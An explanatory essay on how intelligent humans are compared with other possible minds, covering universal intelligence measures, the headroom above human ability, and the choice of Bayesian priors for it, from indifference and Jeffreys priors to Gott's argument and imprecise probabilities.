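# How intelligent are humans compared with other possible minds? Choosing and updating a prior

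## What does it mean to ask where humans stand among possible minds?

People judge intelligence by comparison with the minds they know, which are mostly other people, some animals and, lately, computer programs. These are a small and unrepresentative sample of the minds that could exist. Nobody has a list or a random sample of the rest, so nobody can look up where humans rank. The answer still matters in practice, because the closer someone thinks humans are to the highest possible intelligence, the more reason they have to doubt a report of a machine far more intelligent than humans.

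In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter discussed the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines might design better machines, which would design better ones still. He asked whether humans are so low on the scale of intelligence that people watching this process would see something like an explosion. Humans might instead already be near the upper limit, in which case a machine with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than a person but not incomprehensible to one. Hutter thought that people tend to assume the low position too readily. Observers have often dismissed some behaviour as irrational and later found it rational, once they identified the goal it served, so perhaps humans are near-optimal at achieving their goals. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either," he wrote.

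Hutter's doubt rests on extrapolation. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in each case by more than speed, and he knew of no good argument that the series should stop at humans. This is a fairly weak argument, since a series that has risen so far need not keep rising. People typically reason this way about the subject because they have no sample of possible minds to consult, so they rely on what already seemed plausible to them.

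A prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence under discussion. To update it, they multiply the prior odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a finding is three times as probable if there is a great deal of room above humans as it is if humans are near the top. A reader who began at even odds ends at three to one in favour of a great deal of room, or 75 per cent. A reader who began at nine to one against it ends at three to one against, or 25 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly and still disagree. Enough evidence would eventually bring them together, but one known technological species and a few decades of AI may not be enough.

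One common way to choose a prior is to treat humans as one member of a population, called the reference class, or as one draw from it. The prior depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Most people would rank humans first in intelligence among living mammals, but humans might rank anywhere among all the species that have ever built a radio telescope, on any planet.

### Rank, headroom and the population

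Hutter's question involves two quantities, and neither determines the other. Rank is the share of a stated population of minds that is less intelligent than humans. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, which is the best performance possible with stated resources. If humans surpass 990 minds in a population of a thousand, their rank is 99 per cent, whether the ten minds above them are slightly more intelligent or so much more intelligent that the gap between a human and a mouse is negligible in comparison. Humans might also fall below most of a population and still have hardly any headroom, if most of its members are close to a ceiling just above the human level. So a person can consistently believe both that humans are smarter than nearly every possible mind and that machines could be vastly smarter than humans.

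Rank means nothing until someone names the population, and the debate slides between three of them.

The widest comparison group is the set of all programs that count as minds. It is infinite, so "99 per cent of it" has no meaning until someone decides how much weight to give each program. Humans' rank also depends on what counts as a mind. If thermostats count, and short programs get more weight than long ones, humans outrank almost everything. If only systems that can learn a language count, humans could rank far lower.

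Species that evolve and build technology form a much smaller population. It excludes species below the civilisation threshold, the lowest level of intelligence at which a species can start a technological civilisation. Humans are its only known member.

Claims about AI concern machines that people could build. Which machines belong in this population depends on the hardware and the date, and unlike evolved species, they come from designers who are trying to make them capable. Humans could be the most intelligent evolved species in the galaxy and still rank near the bottom of this population. Hutter considered biological and software minds separately. He saw no good argument that humans are near the top of the possible biological scale, and still less that they are near the top of a scale that includes software minds. An argument about one population needs further support before it can be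 applied to another. For example, if humans turned out to be unusual in the space of all programs, that would be little evidence about how capable a machine engineers could build in fifty years.

### Which human

"Human" is as loose a term as "mind". It can mean a typical adult, the best expert in a field, or an institution with its libraries and computers. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes two thinkers who used different standards. The mathematician I. J. Good, in his 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine, required it to far surpass any person "however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom set one mark at parity with an individual human and another at parity with the combined intellect of all humanity. A system could pass Bostrom's first mark and still be very far from the second.

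It is unclear how far apart one person and humanity as a whole are in intelligence. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, claimed that an AI combining all the narrow systems of its day would already outperform any single person on average, across all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole seen as a single agent". One person learns only a few fields, and people cannot simply transfer their skills to one another. Hutter, however, found no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is, although an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant.

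The comparison also depends on whether tools count as part of human ability. Computers can predict a person's age, sex and smoking status from an image of the retina, which Yampolskiy lists among the tasks that no unaided human could learn. A hospital that owns the software can do it easily. If the hospital's performance counts as human, human performance rises whenever someone builds a better machine, and no machine on sale can be superhuman for long. The usual convention avoids this by calling a system superhuman on a task if it does better than the best people working without it. "Generally superhuman" is a much stronger term for a system that does better at nearly all cognitive tasks.

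### One scale for every mind

All of this assumes that one can put minds in order at all. The most ambitious attempt to justify the assumption is a formula in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which starts from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so that a card game, a maze and a stock market all qualify. Legg and Hutter take every environment that a computer could simulate, score the agent in each, and add up the scores with weights:

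$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ runs over the environments. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, a form of Occam's razor that makes simple environments count most.

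Two environments are enough to show how the sum works. One is a guessing game in which the agent continues a repeating pattern, and the other is a maze. Suppose the shortest program for the pattern game is 2 bits long, which gives it a weight of 1/4, and the shortest for the maze is 5 bits long, which gives it a weight of 1/32. (Real programs are much longer.) An agent that scores 0.9 in the pattern game and 0.2 in the maze gets 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.231. But a different reference machine could have a built-in command for mazes, so that the maze takes 2 bits and the pattern game 5.

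| Agent | Pattern game | Maze | Total if patterns are simple | Total if mazes are simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern specialist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Maze specialist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.181 | 0.269 |
| All-rounder | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.280 |

Changing the reference machine reverses the ranking of the two specialists, but the all-rounder still ranks first because it does at least as well as both of them in every environment.

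Nobody can measure a human's score on this scale directly. Legg and Joel Veness wrote in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the measure's major drawback is that it is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The scale does have a maximum score, which belongs to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment at once and picks the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so no real machine reaches that maximum.

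That bound is a poor guide to headroom because it ignores limits on resources. Headroom concerns the best performance possible with a stated amount of time, memory and energy. Legg and Hutter considered adding such limits to the definition of intelligence but called the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that ordinary computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, for example by storing AIXI's first moves in a gigantic lookup table. The proof is sound but has no bearing on what anyone could build, because the table would have to be absurdly large and somebody would have to know what to put in it.

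### Ceilings within reach and out of reach

Hutter used two games to show that ceilings differ in whether players can reach them. In a world made up only of tic-tac-toe, the optimal strategy is easy to learn from repeated play and further intelligence can't improve on it, so a child who never makes a mistake has no room to improve. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game and choose accordingly. That search is far too large to carry out in practice, so human and machine players can get closer to the ceiling but never reach it. Hutter added in passing that the universe might just contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player.

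How far someone is below the ceiling also depends on the choice of units. Let I be chess skill on a scale where perfect play is 1. A player who goes from 0.9 to 0.99 has improved by 10%. Hutter rescales the same skill as 1/(1−I), which takes the player from 10 to 100, a tenfold gain, and puts perfect play at infinity. The choice of scale doesn't change who beats whom. Hutter found the original scale more plausible because a step of 0.001 anywhere on it makes a player only slightly better, but he allowed that a tiny lead in score might decide everything in a winner-takes-all contest.

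Rescaling of this kind can change the headroom but never the rank, because the players stay in the same order. So "a thousand times smarter than a human" means nothing without a unit. Some tasks have natural units, such as games won, hours needed or errors per page, but there is no agreed unit for intelligence as a whole.

### The choice of reference machine

In the table above, a shift of three bits per environment reversed the order of two agents. Leike and Hutter showed that such changes can have a much larger effect. They describe an environment in which one first action brings full reward for ever and the other brings none, and they choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

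Someone who knows what AIXI would do first can therefore rig the test by attaching the punishment to that action. AIXI, the most intelligent agent on the old machine, then scores arbitrarily close to zero. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective", although Hutter had helped invent the measure and had called it objective three years earlier.

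Changing the reference machine matters little in the theory of prediction. It alters the complexity of anything by at most a constant number of bits, so a predictor makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the data correct it. But a difference of that size can change each weight by up to a constant factor, which is enough to reorder agents when we add up their weighted scores.

Leike and Hutter say that the rigged machines should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. They report that Markus Müller looked for a stable average over all machines, based on how briefly each can simulate the others, and found that none exists. Requiring a natural machine to have a short translation into some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. Perhaps all sensible machines would put humans in roughly the same place, but nobody has shown this.

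### Many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the single scale on different grounds in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium. He argues that if intelligence were a single quantity, one could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. No evidence supports such a ranking. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is very bad at most of what people find easy. Kelly sees intelligence as a mixture of many kinds of cognition, so he considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He adds that human minds are one very specific mixture that evolved for survival on this planet, and that engineers cannot optimise every dimension of intelligence at once.

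In the same essay, Kelly asks why humans could not be at the maximum. This conflicts with the rest of the essay because a maximum needs a scale, a difficulty he sets aside to ask the question. The question makes sense for one dimension at a time, but his own examples show that humans are not at the maximum in arithmetic or memory, where calculators and search engines have already passed them.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, because generality is judged by the range of tasks that humans meet. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet notes that people are good at intuitively sketching a short route through a set of points. On the similar problem of finding the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of going each time to the farthest point. People are also unable, in practice,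 to think in four or more spatial dimensions. Still, Chollet wrote that there is no reason in advance to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound.

This disagreement became public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as an AI researcher at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain, like a computer, can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and three co-authors responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman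 Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al.). They wrote that even if the brain has that capacity, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

As far as headroom goes, the two sides are closer than they sound. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis, in The Decoder's account, agrees that Carlsen may not be strictly optimal and is more impressed that creatures evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all. What a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory says nothing about how well it performs with the amounts it has, and headroom depends on the latter. (Whether this universality would let people follow, slowly, whatever a higher mind could think is a separate dispute.)

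The standard reply to Kelly comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Russell accepts a good part of Kelly's premise. He agrees that one person may have more spatial intelligence than another but less social intelligence, and he calls comparing the Go program AlphaGo with Google's search engine quite meaningless. But he argues that a machine could exceed human capabilities in all the relevant dimensions, which would make it smarter than a human even by Kelly's standard. The all-rounder in the table is the simplest case because it is at least as good in every dimension, so ranking it requires no agreed weights.

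Leike and Hutter also proved that, over the class of all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any two agents, some environment rewards the apparently worse one for exactly the moves it makes and gives the other nothing. So no possible mind is better than humans at everything, if "everything" includes all computable environments. Russell's reply works only if "relevant" restricts the comparison to a limited list of tasks, such as those people have some reason to care about (proving theorems, designing drugs, running a company). There is no obvious reason for that list to include an environment that punishes an agent forever for pressing the wrong button first.

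Kelly's engineering argument, that a machine which does everything will do nothing best, is weaker as an argument about humans. Goldfeder and colleagues give the stronger version, that for a fixed amount of energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat one that handles many. But the human brain is also a generalist, and it runs on little energy. A machine with far more energy could lose to specialist machines at every task and still beat people at nearly all of them.

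Comparison is harder when a system is brilliant at some relevant tasks but fails at others that most people manage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence" and expect AI to show it. They argue that any formula for combining such a mix of abilities into a precise score is arbitrary, because another formula, about as plausible, will give a very different score. Yet they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric of narrowness. We can safely make comparisons that come out the same under every weighting anyone would seriously defend. When sensible weightings disagree, there may be no fact about whether the machine or the human is more intelligent overall, but we can still ask how much better than the best people it is possible to be at each task.

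## What prior follows if every level of intelligence is treated alike?

Nobody has measured how far the ceiling lies above the best people on most tasks that matter, so a prior for this headroom has to be based on something other than data. The simplest proposal is to treat every possible ceiling as equally likely. This applies the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, although he was critical of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes. It works well in simple cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and nothing distinguishes them, each door gets a probability of one third.

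To apply the principle to headroom, let M be the ceiling (the best possible performance with the stated resources) divided by the best human performance. If the best person can solve 20 problems an hour and the ceiling is 200, M is 10. M is at least 1 if the stated resources are at least those of a human. How probable is it that M exceeds 10?

### Three ignorant priors

The best people have already reached a share of the ceiling equal to 1/M. One possible prior, the share prior, treats every share between 0 and 1 as equally likely. M exceeds 10 when the share is below one tenth, so the probability that M exceeds 10 is 10 per cent.

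Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude would give every factor of ten the same probability. That requires an upper bound, so suppose that M is at most a million. There are six factors of ten between 1 and a million, and five of them are above 10, so the probability that M is above 10 is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. This is called the log prior because it is uniform in the logarithm of M.

We can also treat every value of M alike, again up to a million. Only 9 of the 999,999 units between 1 and a million lie below 10, so the probability that M exceeds 10 is about 99.999 per cent. We call this the multiple prior.

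| Treated alike | M at most 100 | M at most a million | M at most a million million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ceiling reached (1/M) | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Order of magnitude (log M) | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| Multiple of the human level (M) | 91% | 99.999% | over 99.999% |

No fact about brains, computers or evolution went into this table. The choice of variable and of upper bound produced every number in it.

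The multiple prior is the easiest to reject. With a bound of a million, it puts half its probability on ceilings more than 500,000 times the human level, which hardly anyone would claim to believe if asked directly. Its holder would also need evidence about 111,000 times as probable under a low ceiling as under a high one just to reach even odds on M exceeding 10, while a holder of the log prior would need evidence only 5 times as probable.

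All three priors assume that "ten times the human level" means something, which requires a ratio scale, one with a true zero and equal units. Problems solved per hour is such a scale, but temperature in Celsius is not, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Intelligence as a whole is not on a ratio scale either, because it has no agreed unit. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) raised a similar quibble about forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence, pointing out that the growth is merely linear if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Hutter's rescaling of chess skill, which puts perfect play at infinity, would make M infinite whatever the prior.

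### The cube factory

Joseph Bertrand published paradoxes of this kind in 1889. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. Treating every side length as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot. A cube with a side of half a foot has faces of a quarter of a square foot and a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot, so treating every face area as equally likely gives the same cubes a probability of 1/4, and treating every volume as equally likely gives 1/8.

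The share prior has the same defect. Suppose one person scores problem-solvers by problems solved per hour and another by the square of that number. Each thinks the best human score is equally likely to be any share of the ceiling on that person's scale. The first gives a 10 per cent probability to a ceiling more than ten times the best human rate, and the second gives it 1 per cent. Someone who used the square root would give it 32 per cent.

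According to Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to distinguish several problems that the question treats as one, and the other is to show that the question, properly posed, has a single answer. If we knew that the cube factory's machine picked a volume at random and then filled a mould, volume would be the right variable. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what sets the upper limit on intelligence.

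### Scale invariance

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to find the right variable by symmetry. If two descriptions of a problem leave someone with the same knowledge, he argued, they should lead to the same probabilities. Take a positive quantity t of unknown size, with probability density p(t), and change the unit so that every value is multiplied by q. The two descriptions must agree about each possible outcome, and by Jaynes's argument the density must have the same form in both. Together these conditions require

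$$q\,p(qt) = p(t) \quad \text{for every } q > 0,$$

and the only solution is p(t) = constant/t. This is the Jeffreys prior, after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. It gives the range from 1 to 10 the same probability as the range from 10 to 100, so with an upper bound it is the log prior.

A uniform prior on log M has an advantage over the share prior because it gives the same probabilities when the scale is squared, as long as the upper bound is squared too. Squaring doubles every logarithm, so a prior that is uniform in log M is also uniform in log M². But without an upper bound the total probability is infinite, and as the bound rises, the probability that M is below 10 shrinks towards zero.

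The argument for the Jeffreys prior is also weaker than it looks. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, the philosopher John Norton (2008) objects that someone measuring in minutes and someone measuring in seconds are not in the same state of knowledge, because they know how their units are related, so one of them can expect a number 60 times larger. The problem is worse for headroom because M is already a ratio. Changing the unit of performance doesn't change M, so a prior that puts nearly all its probability just above 1 is as independent of units as any other. To get the log prior, one must also assume that the best human level is no guide to where the ceiling is, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to settle.

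Norton also shows that demanding enough symmetry leaves no possible prior. Let x be the share of the ceiling that humans have reached, and suppose we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. We could describe the same situation by 1 − x or by 1 − √(2x − x²), both of which also lie between 0 and 1. Applying either transformation twice gives back x, so the old and new descriptions are symmetrical. If our ignorance is the same under every description, the first transformation requires the probability that x is below 0.2 to equal the probability that it is above 0.8. The second requires it to equal the probability that x is above 0.4. The probability that x is between 0.4 and 0.8 must therefore be zero. Repeating the argument with numbers other than 0.2 gives zero probability to the rest of the range.

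We need some knowledge of what x is to dismiss 1 − √(2x − x²) as a contrived quantity that nobody would use. Norton concludes that we can assign equal probabilities only when we know enough to pick out the right way to divide up the possibilities.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also championed the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly they are spread. Under the principle, we choose the most even spread that fits what we already know. For a finite list of options with nothing else known, this means equal probabilities. No completely even spread exists over an infinite range of options, so we have to add a constraint that the principle doesn't supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no general theory of which constraint to apply when.

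The estimated headroom depends heavily on the constraint. Suppose someone decides that M averages 10 and looks for the most even spread over M from 1 upwards. The result is an exponential curve, with a 37 per cent chance that M exceeds 10 and about one chance in 60,000 that it exceeds 100. If they instead decide that the base-10 logarithm of M averages 1 and look for the most even spread over the logarithm, the chance that M exceeds 10 is still 37 per cent, but the chance that it exceeds 100 is about 14 per cent. Both approaches require choosing a scale and guessing an average.

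### Gott's argument

The share prior has the same form as the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's "delta-t argument", a well-known rule for predicting how long things last. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott assumed that an observer sees a thing at a random point in its lifetime. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so there is a 10 per cent chance that its whole life is more than ten times its present age. More generally, the chance that its future is at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y), and with 95 per cent confidence its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott took humanity to be 200,000 years old and predicted that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

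If we replace the age with the best human level and the lifetime with the ceiling, we get exactly the share prior. This prior gives a 95 per cent chance that M is between about 1.03 and 40.

Gott tested his rule on a sample of 313 world leaders in power on the day his article appeared. The 95 per cent range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case still open, according to Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. The physicist Carlton Caves accepts that the rule works for a sample chosen without regard to age, but denies that it follows for a particular thing whose age we know. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, described finding six dogs over ten years old among the pets in his department and offering to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves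 offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs were dead. Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. Caves has a strong case here, because everyone knows roughly how long dogs live, and that knowledge should override the rule.

Caves shows that, for a thing of known age, Gott's rule holds only if the prior density for the total duration T is proportional to 1/T², which is reasonable only when nothing we know suggests a time scale. The share prior has a density proportional to 1/M², so it is likewise reasonable only when nothing we know suggests a typical size for the headroom.

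Gott's argument also assumes a random moment of observation, but the human level is not a random draw from the range between zero and the ceiling. A puzzle of Jeffreys's, which Gott retells, shows how much that assumption contributes. A traveller arrives in a town, boards the first tram he sees, which is number 100, and wonders how many trams the town has. He starts with the log prior, which has a density proportional to 1/n. If there are n trams, his chance of boarding number 100 is 1/n, so his updated density is proportional to 1/n². This gives a 50 per cent chance that the town has at least 200 trams and a 10 per cent chance that it has at least 1,000.

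In the same way, someone who holds the log prior for M and then treats the human level as a random draw ends up with the share prior. The probability that M exceeds 10 falls from 83 to 10 per cent, so the assumption has the same effect as a Bayes factor of 45 against M exceeding 10. Caves rejects the corresponding step for durations. He argues that long-lived things are more likely to be under way when someone looks, and that this cancels the factor that favours short lives.

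### Ignorance about orders of magnitude

A similar problem arises in estimating the chance that a suitable planet produces intelligent life. The observable universe has roughly 10²¹ rocky planets, so we probably have company if that chance is well above 10⁻²¹. The physicist Max Tegmark argued from a log prior that we are probably alone, since the chance could just as well be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, objected that this prior leaves the lower bound open. If the exponent can be as low as about −10¹²², a limit suggested by fundamental physics, the prior probability of company is so small that no signal could persuade anyone, because fraud or hallucination would always be a more probable explanation.

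Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that intelligent life requires. If each has an independent probability of one half, ten conditions give a chance of 1 in 1,024 and a hundred give about 10⁻³⁰. Lacki suggests that someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the number of conditions should give each order of magnitude equal probability. This makes the prior uniform in the logarithm of the logarithm of the chance. With a lower bound based on the number of possible genomes, Lacki got an 18 per cent probability that aliens exist in the observable universe. Other assumptions gave between 1.4 and 47 per cent.

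We can apply the same approach to headroom. Suppose that reaching the ceiling takes an unknown number of independent improvements, each of which doubles performance. Three improvements would make M equal to 8, and twenty would make it about a million. We can adapt Lacki's formula by making ln(1 + ln M) uniform. The probability that M exceeds 10 is then 31 per cent with an upper bound of 100, 56 per cent with a bound of a million and 64 per cent with a bound of a trillion. Even with an absurdly high bound of 10¹⁰⁰, the probability that M is 10 or less is 22 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under the log prior.

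The formula still contains arbitrary choices. Lacki added the 1 because a pure log log prior puts infinite weight on one end of the range, which for headroom is the case where humans are already at the ceiling. Using base 10 for the inner logarithm raises the 56 per cent to 64 per cent. A bigger problem is that nobody knows whether improvements in intelligence multiply. In an example from Walsh, each generation of a machine improves by half as much as the one before, and the machine never exceeds twice its original intelligence.

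### No reason either way

Walsh thought that intelligence might have limits, as speed does. He also mentioned Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships per person, which is based on the observed link between primates' brain size and the size of their social groups. He saw no reason to suppose that humans are at or close to the limit of intelligence, or that the limit must be far beyond them. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and he thought that physical limits on electronic machines were likely to be much higher than the biological limits on brains.

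On this position, the odds between "near" and "far" depend on how we divide the possibilities. Norton takes an example from Keynes, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain and we don't know which. If we treat the three alike, France gets a probability of one third. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, France gets one half. Likewise, "humans are near the limit" gets one half if the only alternative is "far", but one third if we split "far" into "up to a thousand times" and "more than a thousand times".

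Norton himself drops the assumption that a probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. A completely ignorant person would give the same degree of belief to "M exceeds 10", "M does not exceed 10" and "M exceeds 1,000". These degrees of belief can't be ordinary probabilities, because M could lie between 10 and 1,000, which would make "M exceeds 10" more probable than "M exceeds 1,000". His approach fits Walsh's position better than even odds do, but it gives no prior odds for a Bayes factor to multiply.

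### Using several priors at once

A compromise is to keep a set of priors instead of choosing one. The share, log and multiple priors together give a range from 10 to 99.999 per cent for M exceeding 10, which represents our ignorance more honestly than any single number in it would. The standard rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to update each prior separately on the same evidence. The philosopher Seamus Bradley defends such sets by arguing that no single prior can respect every symmetry that complete ignorance seems to demand. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022), he argues that sets do better at this and still allow learning from evidence.

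The drawback of using a set of priors is that the answer may stay vague even after a lot of evidence. Suppose we find evidence that is a hundred times as probable if M is at most 10 as it is if M is higher. (For simplicity, let this Bayes factor be the same for every prior in the set, although it would really depend on how each one spreads its probability above 10.) The probability that M is above 10 falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent under the share prior and from 83 to 5 per cent under the log prior, but only to 99.9 per cent under the multiple prior, so the set still spans nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent.

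If the set contains every possible starting probability between 0 and 1, no finite amount of evidence narrows it, because some member is always stubborn enough to resist. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* credits this objection, known as belief inertia, to Roger White and Aron Vallinder. Bradley replies that many sets avoid it. He considers a coin of unknown bias and priors that give the next toss a probability of heads of

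$$\frac{\gamma\lambda + h}{\lambda + n}$$

after h heads in n tosses. Here γ is the starting probability and λ measures how stubbornly the prior sticks to it. If λ is 10 and γ can be anything between 0 and 1, then 45 heads in 90 tosses narrow the range to between 45 and 55 per cent. Complete disagreement about where to start does no lasting harm, as long as there is a limit on stubbornness.

Evidence about the ceiling on intelligence is scarce and indirect, so the limit on a prior's stubbornness matters more here than for a coin, which can be tossed repeatedly. The multiple prior is a good candidate for removal because it would take a Bayes factor of about 111,000 to bring it to even odds. The share and log priors leave a starting range of 10 to 83 per cent. Evidence favouring a high ceiling by a factor of 3 would only move that range to between 25 and 94 per cent, while a factor of 100 would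 move it to between 92 and 99.8 per cent.

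## What follows from treating humans as a random draw from all minds?

Even without an agreed scale for intelligence, we can rank minds from least to most intelligent. If we treat humans as a random draw from some population, we can work out where they would probably rank. For instance, a random member of a population of a thousand has a 99 per cent chance of ranking below the top ten. This doesn't show how much more intelligent than humans other minds could be, and the result depends on whether the population consists of possible programs, evolved species or observers.

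### Possible programs

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software. He argues that if materialism is true, a computer could accurately simulate a human or animal mind, so minds are the programs that show intelligence when run. A program is a string of binary digits, and therefore a number. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, Yampolskiy takes a mind whose favourite number is N and copies it with N + 1 as the favourite, then N + 2, and so on. Each copy knows something the others don't, so he counts it as a new mind. Since each mind corresponds to a whole number, one can put them all in a single endless list.

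Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) argued in *Artificial Fun* that the majority of possible minds are more intelligent than humans, because human minds can perform only a limited number of all possible cognitive algorithms. They noted that in 2012 Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had called this insight another example of a Copernican revolution.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A program that multiplies 40-digit numbers instantly and does nothing else performs an algorithm beyond any human, but nobody would call it more intelligent than a human. A larger mind isn't necessarily more intelligent either. In Yampolskiy's own proof, a mind whose favourite number has a billion digits needs far more memory than the original but is no cleverer. His second proof slows a mind down by one nanosecond per step, then by two, and so on without end. Starting with a human mind, this produces infinitely many minds that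 do worse than humans at anything with a deadline.

The word "majority" is also a problem if the list of possible minds is infinite, because we can't give every mind on it the same probability. Probabilities have to add up to 1, but these would add up to zero if each were zero, and to infinity if each were anything above zero.

If we instead measure the share of smarter-than-human minds among the first thousand on the list, then the first million, and so on, the value it settles at depends on the order of the list. Suppose there are infinitely many smarter minds and infinitely many duller ones. We can list these same minds in different orders. If we alternate smarter and duller minds, the share is 50 per cent. If we put nine duller minds after each smarter one, it is 10 per cent, and if we put nine smarter minds after each duller one, it is 90 per cent.

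Yampolskiy suggests listing minds by the size of their numbers. This seems natural, but the numbers depend on the programming language, and the order favours short programs more than one might expect. Suppose the computer ignores anything after a program's last instruction. Then one in 1,024 of all longer strings begins with a given 10-bit program and behaves exactly like it, but only about one in a million begins with a given 20-bit program. Counting strings therefore gives the same rule that Legg and Hutter used for environments, in which each additional bit halves the weight.

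Weighting by simplicity at least gives "most minds" a meaning. Whether most minds are smarter than humans depends on how much computing power and time they have. Yampolskiy points out that a mind with infinite computing power could solve any problem by brute force, and a brute-force search takes only a short program. Within a realistic time limit, the same program would solve hardly anything, and humans would easily outrank it.

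### Evolved species

The species that evolve and build technology are a more manageable population. Suppose we know of no difference between humans and the others that bears on intelligence. Every order of intelligence among them is then equally probable, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. If we know n species and meet a new one, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the most intelligent (ignoring ties), so the chance that the new one beats the best of the others is

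$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Humans are the only technological species we know of, so n is 1 and the chance is 1/2.

This calculation avoids the main problem with the priors for headroom. Squaring a scale or taking its logarithm leaves the order of the species unchanged, so the answer is 1/2 on every scale. The calculation also lets us learn from experience. Humans and two other species, A and B, can come in six orders. If we find that A is more intelligent than humans, three of those orders remain, and B ranks above humans in two of them, so the chance that B is also more intelligent than humans rises to 2/3.

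The 1/2 chance of being more intelligent than humans applies to any one particular species. If the galaxy contains 99 other technological species, the chance that at least one of them is more intelligent than humans is 99 per cent. So someone can consistently think that humans are probably not the most intelligent species in the galaxy and that the next species we meet has an even chance of being more intelligent than us.

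Exchangeability fails once we know of a relevant difference. The astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire used to tell his students that, statistically, humans have to be "the dumbest guys in the galaxy", according to the University of Arkansas' *The Implications of Cosmic Silence* (2017). He reasoned that humans have had technology for only about 100 years, while others might have had it for millions or billions. This is better evidence about technology than about intelligence, since a species can accumulate knowledge without becoming more intelligent. But a species with a million years of technology could also have redesigned its own brains, so the argument raises the chance that another technological species is more intelligent than us somewhat above 1/2. The argument that humans, as the first species on Earth to start a technological civilisation, are probably only just intelligent enough for it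 would also raise that chance.

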